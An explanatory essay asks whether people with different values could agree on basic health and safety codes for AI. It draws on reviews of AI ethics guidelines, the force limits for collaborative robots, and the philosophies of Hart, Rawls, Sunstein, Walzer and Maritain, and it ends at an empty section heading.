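# Basic Health and Safety Codes for AI: What People with Different Values Could Agree On

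## What a safety code is and how it differs from ethical principles

A health and safety code is a set of specific, checkable rules that a product or its maker must meet to prevent physical or psychological injury. Such codes exist for buildings, wiring, machinery and food, and people can apply them without agreeing on what makes a society just or a life go well. In artificial intelligence (AI), ethical principles came before safety codes. From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies published statements committing themselves to values such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy.

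A health and safety code for AI would be narrower than those statements. It would list the ways in which an AI product must not injure people or make them ill, and include a test for each. The idea is appealing because people, companies and governments with very different ethical and political outlooks might accept the same short list. Whether they could depends partly on what a code is, and on why it might succeed where general principles have had little effect.

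### Basic terms

Safety engineers give a few ordinary words fixed meanings. The UK's product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, wrote its *Risk Lexicon* because several definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" were in use and its staff needed consistent ones. A widely shared set of definitions comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) bring together national standards bodies.

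A hazard is a possible source of harm. A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard whether or not anyone is in the kitchen. Harm is the injury, such as the burn on a child's arm after the pan tips over. ISO and IEC also count damage to property and the environment as harm, but a health and safety code leaves these aside. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO and IEC break the probability down into how often people come near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once the event starts. In the kitchen, a pan handle that sticks out over the edge of the stove makes a spill more likely, and a toddler standing nearby cannot get out of the way.

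A safety code consists of rules that can be tested. For example, it could require every new kettle to switch itself off before it boils dry, which anyone can check with a kettle and a little water. An ethical principle, such as "Be fair to your guests", is a general statement of value that does not include a test for whether it has been met. Everyone at a dinner can accept this principle and still disagree about whether fairness means equal portions or larger ones for the hungry.

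Value pluralism is the lasting disagreement among reasonable people and societies about what is good and right. For example, one dinner guest thinks it wrong to eat meat, another thinks it a religious duty to share lamb on a feast day, and a third thinks the choice is nobody else's business. None of them is confused, and more argument will not settle the disagreement, but all three would want basic safety features such as a kettle that switches itself off.

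Safety codes also depend on values. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". The engineer's definition of "safe" therefore already includes a judgement about what matters. A code changes where people make that judgement and how visible the result is.

### What reviewers found in AI ethics statements

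*Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 AI ethics statements and coded each by theme. Companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies wrote 18. Of the 84, 88% appeared after 2016.

Eleven principles emerged from the coding, and none appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Beneficence (the duty to do good) appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

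Non-maleficence is the principle that matters most for a safety code, but there is less agreement on it than the count suggests. Jobin and colleagues counted a document if it mentioned any of several related ideas, including safety, security, protection, precaution and bodily or mental integrity. Even so, only 60 of the 84 documents qualified, and those 60 differed on what harm meant. Most took it to mean discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. A few meant lost skills, lost trust or economic damage, and psychological harm came up only occasionally. Some said AI should never cause foreseeable harm, while others treated some damage as unavoidable and asked developers to assess and reduce it.

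Jobin and colleagues found the same thing with the other principles. Authors who used the same word differed over what it meant, why it mattered, which people and issues it covered, and how to put it into effect. The authors who converged on these words were also a fairly narrow group. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had a statement of its own in the collection. The documents are therefore weak evidence that people across the world's moral traditions agree even on which words to use.

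Other reviewers drew up shorter lists, which *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates. Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 guidelines and found convergence only on accountability, privacy and fairness. Khan and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in 2022 and found the same three principles plus transparency. Neither list includes avoiding harm, although the five-principle lists of Jobin and colleagues and of an earlier review by Floridi and colleagues do. Part of the difference probably comes from how finely each reviewer divided the principles, since Hagendorff and Khan each started from 22 and Jobin from 11. The consensus is not firm if it depends on how reviewers categorize the principles.

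Hagendorff's table in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also records which practical issues each guideline raised. Certification of AI products, a basic tool of product safety, appears in only four of the documents. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) highlights two tasks that Jobin and colleagues left to the international community: turning principles into practice and bringing voluntary ethics codes into line with legislation. Progress on the first has been slow. According to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), ethics frameworks still rarely explain in operational detail how to select data, align a model with its intended behaviour or monitor it after release.

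### Why principles that work in medicine may not work in AI

Lists of AI principles look similar to the four principles that doctors and ethics committees have long used in medicine: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Many supporters of AI principles found this encouraging. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

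One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors broadly share a common aim, the patient's health. They also owe patients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. They build systems for clients whose interests may conflict with those of the people the systems score or sort, and a company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals face financial pressures too, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's interests. Without such protection, weighing one principle against another becomes a competition between interests.

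Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to more exact norms of conduct for doctors. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never learn how their design choices affected people.

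Medicine also has established methods for turning its principles into daily practice. These include ethics committees, licensing boards and accumulated precedents, which doctors have tested and revised over generations. In AI, individual developers must do this work, interpreting words such as "fairness" and "dignity" themselves. Philosophers call such concepts "essentially contested" because people can sincerely and rationally hold rival interpretations of them, which lead to different requirements. Mittelstadt concludes that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the rules someone derives from it. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement needs its own justification.

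The last support is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose the licence to practise. The two largest professional associations in computing, the IEEE and the ACM, can expel a member, but that person can keep working in the field. This part of Mittelstadt's argument is the most dated, since he wrote five years before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. But the problem remains. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the comparison with medicine and asks who AI ethics rules could be imposed on, given that there is no AI profession.

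Product safety codes answer that question by naming whoever makes or installs the product. This answer does not require AI developers to become a profession or to share an aim with the public. But Mittelstadt's logical point applies fully to codes. Agreeing to "do no harm" does not commit anyone to a particular number, so somebody has to defend the number separately.

### From "do no harm" to a number: robots that work beside people

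Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have developed collaborative robots, or cobots, which are lighter arms with rounded edges that share a workspace with people. Such an arm will eventually bump into someone or trap a hand. "Do no harm" is the right principle here, but it doesn't help the engineer set the arm's speed.

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that does help. Its drafters first had to decide what would count as too much. They chose the onset of pain, the point at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain that this threshold is attractive because it is the lowest measurable level of bodily stress above discomfort, so a robot that stays within it should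 not injure anyone.

Researchers at the University of Mainz then pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each began to feel pain. The drafters set the limit for each point at the third quartile of the results, which means that three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain before the pressure reached the limit. The drafters could not have derived that choice from measurements alone, and a committee that read "do no harm" more strictly would have based the limits on the most sensitive volunteers. The force limits come from a separate study, in which researchers for Germany's statutory accident insurers searched 180 publications for forces that would keep any injury below the mildest grade on a standard medical scale.

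DGUV, the accident insurers' association, published the full table of limits in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). For example, the clamping limit for the hand is about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

| Body region | Force limit when clamped (newtons) | Pressure limit when clamped (newtons per square centimetre) |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180 to 190 |
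| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 |
| Face | 65 | 110 |

The limits double for a free impact, in which the body part can recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face. Although the table gives a limit for the face, DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that nothing hits the head, and never to allow contact with the eyes or larynx. The table limits both force and pressure because they cause different injuries. A sharp edge produces high pressure with little force, whereas a broad padded surface can leave the skin unharmed but damage deeper tissue or knock a person over.

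A limit on force is still not a speed setting. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the missing step. They treat the robot as a moving mass *m*R, the body part as a second mass *m*H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. As the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that instant the force on the flesh is at its peak, and the energy in the spring equals the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

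½ × [*m*R *m*H / (*m*R + *m*H)] × *v*² = *F*² / 2*k*

With *F* at its limit, this gives the highest permissible speed:

*v*max = *F*max × √[(*m*R + *m*H) / (*k* *m*R *m*H)]

For example, a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms might strike a worker's forearm. The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, and DGUV's test set-up gives it a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. Under the free-impact limit of 320 newtons, the robot arm may move at up to about 1.2 metres per second. If the forearm is pinned against a bench, it cannot recoil, and the limit falls to 160 newtons. The version of the formula that Zanella and colleagues recommend for trapped limbs then gives a maximum speed of about 0.25 metres per second. A lighter robot could move faster in both cases.

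The installer then has to check the real machine. DGUV describes placing a measuring device in the robot's path, with springs and padding that stand in for the relevant body part. If either the force or the pressure exceeds its limit, the system fails the check. The usual remedy is to lower the force and speed settings and, if the pressure is still too high, to redesign the parts that touch people, with padding, larger surfaces or a softer gripper. Changing the program or parts can alter the forces, so DGUV includes new checks in the inspections that employers must carry out, and it recommends doing these inspections every year.

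In 2025, ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and incorporated the specification into it. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into the new edition unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the requirement to limit contact forces is now a binding part of the standard, although the table of values is in an annex labelled informative. Since 7 September 2026, companies that follow the new edition have also been legally presumed to meet the EU machinery safety requirements it covers, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

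The limits in the 2016 specification may change. Behrens and colleagues call most of them preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. They tested 112 volunteers, using a hand-cranked probe for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, and increased the load until each person reported slight pain. For clamping by a blunt surface, they propose limits of 80 newtons at the breastbone, compared with the current 140 for the chest, and 40 on the cheek, compared with 65. Their figures for the fingers are slightly higher than the current ones. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a similar result from another group of volunteers, whose pain began below the official limits and became unbearable only above them. Work on a replacement for the 2016 specification began in June 2025, according to the German standards institute's entry for *Collaborative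 Safety*, an ISO project on contact thresholds.

### Codes and principles compared

The table below compares ethical principles with safety codes. The left-hand column draws on the reviews of AI ethics statements and on Mittelstadt, and the right-hand column draws on the robot contact limits as they apply in Europe.

| | Ethical principle | Safety code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Often the issuer's own staff or members (24 of 84 statements), or several groups at once (27); 13 name no audience | The manufacturer, the company that installs the robot, and the employer who runs it |
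| What triggers the duty | Usually nothing more definite than developing or using AI | A workplace in which robot and person can touch; later, a repair or a change of program |
| What is measured | Seldom specified | Force and pressure on a named part of the body |
| What counts as failure | Open to interpretation | Either reading above its limit |
| Who checks | Suggestions range from internal teams to governments | The installer before delivery; the employer at regular inspections |
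| What follows a breach | Bad publicity; at most, expulsion from an association | The installer must slow or redesign the system before it can lawfully go on sale |

Some of these contrasts come from a code's wording and others from the law behind it. Anyone can write a measurable rule, but the contrasts in the last two rows exist only because European machinery law requires a risk assessment and a signed declaration before sale. Without legal backing, a code can be as ineffective as a principle. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of professional codes of conduct which found that the existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Those codes were for people rather than machines, but there is little reason to expect an unenforced product code to do better.

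A code also gets longer once engineers have to apply it. The idea behind the robot rule fits in a sentence, but Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee, notes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the second part of the 2025 standard alone runs to more than 250 pages. If people agreed on a brief list for AI, they would have only the code's headings, and most of its text would still need to be written.

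### Box-ticking and the hazards nobody listed

Critics of codes complain that people follow the letter and forget the purpose, and that a list can protect only against the hazards its writers thought of. There is evidence for both complaints. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often treat codes as a checklist rather than as a prompt to think. The standards bodies ISO and IEC support the second complaint by warning that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, although the public tends to take it to mean protected from all hazards.

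The robot rules have had several gaps. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked a safety conference in 2016 whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. The arm may meet the force limits in the contact table and still be dangerous. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition's part on installation did not mention cybersecurity, although an intruder who reprograms a connected robot or turns off its safety functions can make it move unpredictably among people. This gap lasted longer, until 2025. The contact table also doesn't cover the fear a worker may feel beside the arm every shift. DGUV lists psychological strain among the hazards an employer should assess, but gives no limit for it.

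A code may also not account for everyone it is meant to protect. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, so the table cannot show whether a person with a particular disability feels pain at the same pressure or can pull away as quickly. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports a calculated collision force of about 31 newtons, compares it with the 65 newtons allowed for the face, and judges close cooperation with the robot safe. The study also included a detailed risk analysis, which was wise given the table's limits.

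Defenders of codes can accept all of this and reply that principles are still needed to guide the people who write and revise the code. Behrens and colleagues found that men's and women's pain thresholds differ in a number of body regions, and they calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Where women feel pain at lower loads, a limit fitted to that mixture protects them less well than it protects men. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which force measurements cannot settle. Behrens and colleagues also suggest that pain may be too cautious a standard, since early findings suggest that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the load at which pain does. An engineer who cares most about productivity could use that result to argue for higher limits, and a trade union could use the pain data to argue for lower ones. Rules against injury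 also don't establish which machines are worth having, since, as Zanella and colleagues point out, a robot that is never switched on satisfies the safety standards perfectly.

Drafters can also write some of the principle into the code. The 2025 robot standard keeps a general duty to assess risk alongside its specific limits. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only a whole application can be safe, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. An installer who follows that approach has to deal with the knife. But general duties require judgement, which brings back disagreement. Zanella and colleagues warn that ambiguities in the standards may lead to inconsistent risk assessments. A code made up only of general duties would be hard to tell apart from a statement of principles.

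So the reply holds as long as somebody revises the code on time. ISO and IEC tell drafters to review the tolerable level of risk as technology and knowledge advance. Behrens and colleagues published their lower figures for the chest and face in 2022, but the 2025 edition kept the old figures, and people who work beside these robots still rely on them in December 2026.

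## Why people with different values might accept the same safety rules

A trade union and a factory owner can accept the same limit on how hard a robot may press a worker's hand while disagreeing about wages, ownership and what employers owe their staff. Philosophers and legal scholars have offered several explanations for such agreement. These explanations are easiest to compare using the simpler rule that a product must not poison its user.

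Four people might support that rule for different reasons. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, supports it because poisoning causes suffering that a product's ordinary benefits cannot make up for. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who believes that nobody may treat another person merely as a means, objects to a seller hiding a danger to make a sale. A religious believer supports the rule because life is a gift from God, and a manufacturer supports it for fear of lawsuits. All four would vote for the rule, but it is less clear whether they agree on anything else or how long their agreement would last.

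### Hart: shared vulnerability

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sought to explain agreement by facts about the human body. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he rejected the traditional view that a rule must be morally good to count as law, but he accepted that every lasting legal system needs some of the same rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law.

Hart starts from one aim, survival, which nearly everyone shares and takes for granted when discussing how to live together. He lists five facts about human beings. They are vulnerable to bodily attack. They are roughly equal in strength, so even the strongest is in danger when asleep. They care about others, but only up to a point. The food and shelter they need are scarce. Their understanding and willpower are limited, so some of them will break rules that serve everyone in the long run. People like this who want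 to survive need rules against violence, some form of property, and sanctions. Without sanctions, Hart argues, people who keep the rules would lose out to those who don't. The same reasoning applies to a careful manufacturer competing with a careless one.

These facts could have been different. Hart notes that some animals have shells that protect them from their own species, and if humans had them too, there would be one less obvious reason for a rule against killing. But because human bodies are so alike, his account gives a good reason to expect agreement on physical safety. Carbon monoxide, for example, is deadly to people of any religion. His account gives less support to rules against psychological injury, since what people count as psychological injury depends more on their culture.

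Hart also admitted that the protection need not reach everybody. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries by protecting only some of their members. His argument relies on rough equality, because people restrain themselves partly out of fear of what others could do to them. Customers cannot harm a company the way it can harm them, so the law has to make the company vulnerable through fines and lawsuits. Hart saw a similar problem between countries, where sanctions may have no effect on the strongest. By his reasoning, a few powerful countries could keep a stable agreement on AI safety among themselves while people elsewhere went unprotected.

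### Rawls: agreement for moral reasons

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could all support the same principles of justice, and keep supporting them even when the balance of power changed. He developed his answer, the idea of an overlapping consensus, in a 1987 article and in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

Rawls's solution was to state the principles without resting them on any one religion or philosophy, so that each citizen could find support for them in their own beliefs. He compared the shared principles to a module that fits into many systems of belief. His two main conditions were that people be reasonable and that they support the principles on moral grounds. For Rawls, being reasonable includes being willing to live on fair terms with others and not using the state to impose one's own beliefs.

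Rawls used the term modus vivendi, or truce, for an arrangement that people support only because it suits them for now. His example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith, and each side tolerated the other only while too weak to defeat it.

The manufacturer's support for the poison rule is a truce in this sense. If parliament abolished product liability, he would lose his reason to support the rule, while the utilitarian, the Kantian and the believer would keep theirs. Rawls's account therefore leaves out the person whose behaviour most needs to change. Rawls did think that people who grew up under a working truce could come to value it for its own sake. Engineers who have spent their careers under a safety rule may likewise come to see it as part of doing the job properly, but nobody can count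 on that when a rule is new.

### Sunstein: agreeing on the result

Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on general principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), was more interested in how people who disagree about principles can agree on particular cases. Judges disagree about justice as well as religion, and they have many cases to decide quickly. They often do so by agreeing on the result and a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

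Sunstein gives everyday examples. Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because ecosystems depend on those species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Two people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that a driver named Jones broke it, without having a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer on the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Breyer explained that the commission could not work out a rational ranking of crimes because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions", so it relied on past practice.

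In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) advises people to stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the matter, and to move to something more specific when they cannot agree on a general idea. This also lets them show respect for one another, since nobody has to attack another person's deepest beliefs to decide a case.

But an agreement can also leave out the specifics. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that a regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and leave the details to officials who took no part in the negotiations. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers this kind of vague wording crucial to writing constitutions. A safety code needs agreement on the specifics, because an inspector cannot test whether a product meets a requirement as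 vague as "feasible".

Even the poison rule is less specific than it looks, because alcohol is a poison. People who accepted the rule without comparing their reasons now need to compare them. The utilitarian has to weigh the pleasure of drinking against liver disease, and the Kantian asks whether the buyer knew the danger and chose freely. A Muslim may want alcohol banned, while a Catholic drinks wine at Mass. The manufacturer would like to print a warning on the bottle and keep selling it.

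They could follow Sunstein's advice and turn to a narrower rule, such as a limit on methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill people who drink badly made spirits. All four could accept this limit, including a believer who thinks nobody should drink spirits, although they might still argue about how low to set it. They would still agree on a rule, but it would cover much less than the original one, and a legislature or a court would decide about ordinary alcohol.

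### Walzer: what outsiders recognise

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989. Some carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew at once what they meant, although he was watching from a country with a different history. The marchers wanted leaders who did not lie to them and an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for the party elite.

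Walzer thinks morality is "thick" from the beginning, meaning that it is bound up with a people's history, religion and language. He rejects the view that societies start from a few universal rules and add their own traditions later. The "thin" part of a morality is whatever outsiders can recognise in it, and it usually becomes visible in a crisis. It includes rules against murder, torture and tyranny. People can hold these thin rules with great passion because each person's own tradition supports them.

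The poison rule fits this description well. In 2008, investigators discovered that suppliers in China had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk used in infant formula. At least six babies died. Parents all over the world were outraged, and they could understand why Chinese parents were too without knowing anything about Chinese ethics.

Thin morality does not settle how much a society should spend on safety. Walzer observed that medieval Christian communities in Europe organised the care of souls as a public service and left the care of bodies largely to private effort, while modern societies do the opposite. A medieval villager and a modern patient would both condemn a poisoner, but they would probably disagree about how much a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. Walzer also doubted that anyone could write a moral Esperanto, a neutral language that belongs to no tradition.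 If he was right, an international safety code will reflect some of its authors' assumptions, however thin they try to make it.

### Maritain: agreeing as long as nobody asks why

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told a well-known story about people who agreed on something for different reasons. At a meeting of the French national commission for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, someone expressed surprise that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights. Those people replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

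Maritain was not one of the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948. The historian Samuel Moyn says in Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain had no direct part in making the declaration. But people often retell the story as one about the drafters. Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, for example, places it at a drafting session.

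In 1947, UNESCO looked for a common philosophical basis for human rights by sending out between 150 and 170 copies of a survey. It received about 60 replies. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the survey in *Human Rights Back to the Future* (The UNESCO Courier, 2018). Most members of the UN commission responsible for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had apparently not heard of it, and they voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report on it to member states. The replies did not show a consensus. The art historian Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, refused to answer formally because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Some later scholars treated the survey as proof that human rights are universal, which Goodale calls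 implausible in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*.

The declaration is better evidence for Maritain's point than the survey. Forty-eight countries voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. Its text does not base rights on God or on nature, and the delegates deleted the words "by nature" from a draft of the first article. Not stating where rights come from probably made it easier to agree, but the countries that abstained included Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. Less of the world had agreed than the vote suggests, because the UN had only 58 members in 1948 and most Africans lived under colonial governments they had not chosen.

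Maritain thought a shared list of rights would settle less than people hoped. In *Man and the State* (1951), he argues that liberals, communists and his own school of thought could write identical lists and still apply them in opposite ways, because each would rank the rights differently when they conflicted. He gives the example of a French law of 1791 that banned workers from organizing to demand a set wage, as an attack on freedom and on the Declaration of the Rights of Man. A few decades later, trade unionists claimed the freedom to organize as a right.

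A safety code avoids some of this trouble, but not all of it, by leaving most other values off the list. For example, paracetamol is a cheap and useful painkiller, but an overdose can destroy the liver. Two countries with the same poison rule could treat the drug very differently if one cares more about access to medicines and the other about preventing overdoses.

### Does the manufacturer count?

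The five accounts differ most over whether the manufacturer, whose only motive is fear, has really joined the agreement.

| Account | What unites the four people | Is the manufacturer a full party? |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | All of them can be poisoned, and all want to live | Yes; Hart accepts self-interest as a reason for keeping rules |
| Rawls | Each has moral grounds for the rule | No; fear of lawsuits produces only a truce |
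| Sunstein | They accept the same result and a modest reason, such as that poison makes people ill | Yes; nobody has to reveal a deeper reason |
| Walzer | Each one's own tradition condemns poisoning | Only if the manufacturer also shares that moral reaction |
| Maritain | They reach one practical conclusion from rival beliefs | Doubtful; Maritain had people with convictions in mind |

Sunstein's account is the most useful for getting a safety code adopted, because it shows how companies can agree to one without changing their values. Rawls's account explains what could go wrong later. If most of a code's supporters back it out of fear, it will weaken when governments stop enforcing it or when a company becomes powerful enough to ignore those governments. A code is more likely to last if some people inside the companies would defend it even without enforcement.

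### Fair principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asks whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, there would be no reliable way to convince everyone else of it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their differences.

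Gabriel describes a minimalist aim for AI, which is to tie it to some plausible set of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, and a maximalist aim, which is to find the best set of values. A health and safety code clearly serves the minimalist aim. Gabriel thinks it makes sense to start there but expects people to eventually want more, because a safe and reliable system can still be far from what they really want.

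Human rights are one possible source of fair principles. Gabriel notes that writers have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some people defend human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. The difficulty is choosing which rights to use. Rights not to be harmed, known as negative rights, have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI system should do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. This trade-off explains why some proposals for AI rules include only negative rights.

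Gabriel also considers the AI ethics statements that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus. Rawls's theory allows people to support "fairness" for different reasons, but it is a serious problem if they mean different things by it. Some take fairness to require only that a system is free of harmful bias, while others also ask who gains and who loses from the technology, so the two views lead to different system designs.

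Because companies and rich countries wrote so many of the statements, Gabriel asks for principles that come from a genuinely intercultural process, give concrete guidance, and still have people's support after being put into practice. The robot contact limits clearly give concrete guidance, but they are less inclusive, since the pressure limits are based on data from volunteers who were all healthy adults.

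Another method tries to keep power from influencing the choice of principles. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks that people in this position would probably agree that AI should be safe, with less risk of accident and misuse, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. The same reasoning applies to product rules, because someone who might turn out to be the shareholder, the factory worker or the child with a rare allergy has a strong reason to want protection from poisoning.

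The weakness of this method is that nobody has actually agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and a company could fairly say that it never signed one. The thought experiment works better as a check on a draft code. If a rule looks acceptable only to people who know they will never be injured, the drafters should reconsider it.

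Gabriel's last option is to let people vote. Voting gives a rule a legitimacy that thought experiments cannot, because real people have endorsed it. But it raises problems, including who gets to vote and whether the voters should be states or individuals. Kenneth Arrow and later economists also proved that every method of combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking breaks at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable. This is a smaller problem for a safety code than for the maximalist aim, because a safety code needs much less than a complete ranking of values.

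### Cooperation between cultures

Researchers in Cambridge and Beijing made a related argument in 2020, focusing on cooperation between East Asia and the countries of Europe and North America. They argued that people overestimate how much moral differences block cooperation and underestimate how much misunderstanding does. In one of their examples, a Chinese government plan called for China to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government planned to dominate the industry.

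The researchers combined Rawls's idea with Sunstein's. Different cultures may accept the same practical rule for their own reasons, and the researchers thought this makes the rule sturdier because it does not depend on a single philosophy. In an example they took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, Western thought tends to give human beings a special place in the universe and Buddhism does not, but people have found support for the same human rights in both. The researchers also suggested that it might be easier to start by agreeing to avoid threats to safety and security than by agreeing on a vision of a good future, since every culture cares about safety and security.

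Critics worry that a rule acceptable to everyone may have no moral content left. The researchers agree that this would be bad, but think that several independent moral justifications can give a rule more substance. Their argument is persuasive when the rule is concrete. For example, a dairy has to do a lot to comply with a ban on selling poisoned milk, even though the ban is thin in Walzer's sense. By contrast, a promise that AI will "benefit all humankind", a phrase from the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, requires very little of anyone.

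The researchers also recognised that two groups can reach the same rule because one has pressed its values on the other. In health care, for instance, they thought countries may weigh the trade-offs so differently that they need their own standards. One of their examples of agreement despite moral differences is the treaty banning nuclear weapons. At the UN in 2017, 122 countries voted for it, but none of the nuclear-armed states took part. An AI code would be similarly limited if every country joined except those that build the most capable models.

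### Agreement between camps in AI policy

Some of the sharpest disagreements about AI have been among people who want to make it safer. One camp focuses on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while the other worries more about future systems that could threaten whole societies. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps work together on particular policies while keeping their own views, an approach known as incompletely theorized agreement.

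They recommend this when a practical problem is urgent and a disagreement looks impossible to settle soon. For example, both camps might support limits on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation. Both may also want researchers to take more care over publishing their work, one because criminals could misuse it now and the other because of what more advanced systems might do later.

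Stix and Maas compare two fields to show why unity helps. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and, on this reading, missed a chance to influence how the technology developed. During the Cold War, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, built links with Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases show that a group can influence policy by agreeing on specific goals, though they are too few to prove that unity caused the success.

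Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal has limits, including the risk that a careless agreement settles on a vague value instead of a policy. In their example, people can put into practice a certification scheme that names its safety tests, but not a statement that developers should ensure "responsible AI development". The vague statement would discourage argument about principles without producing a usable rule. If the parties drafting a safety code cannot name the test it requires, they have probably not agreed on a policy yet.

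Two groups that quickly settle on a policy may also miss a better one they could have found by continuing to argue. Stix and Maas therefore treat these agreements as a stopgap, and acknowledge that critics may disagree that AI policy is urgent enough to need one.

They also warn that such agreements can be brittle. Because the parties never examined their reasons, they don't know where their agreement ends. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide would have very wide support. Some supporters would back it because they believe suicide is always wrong, and others because people in a crisis often survive it and are glad they did. Suppose a terminally ill user in a country where assisted dying is legal asks the chatbot how to apply. The first group would want the chatbot to refuse, while the second may want it to answer. A narrower rule about users in crisis could keep the support of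 both groups, but its drafters would have to foresee the problem.

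## Proposals for a minimal set of rules for AI

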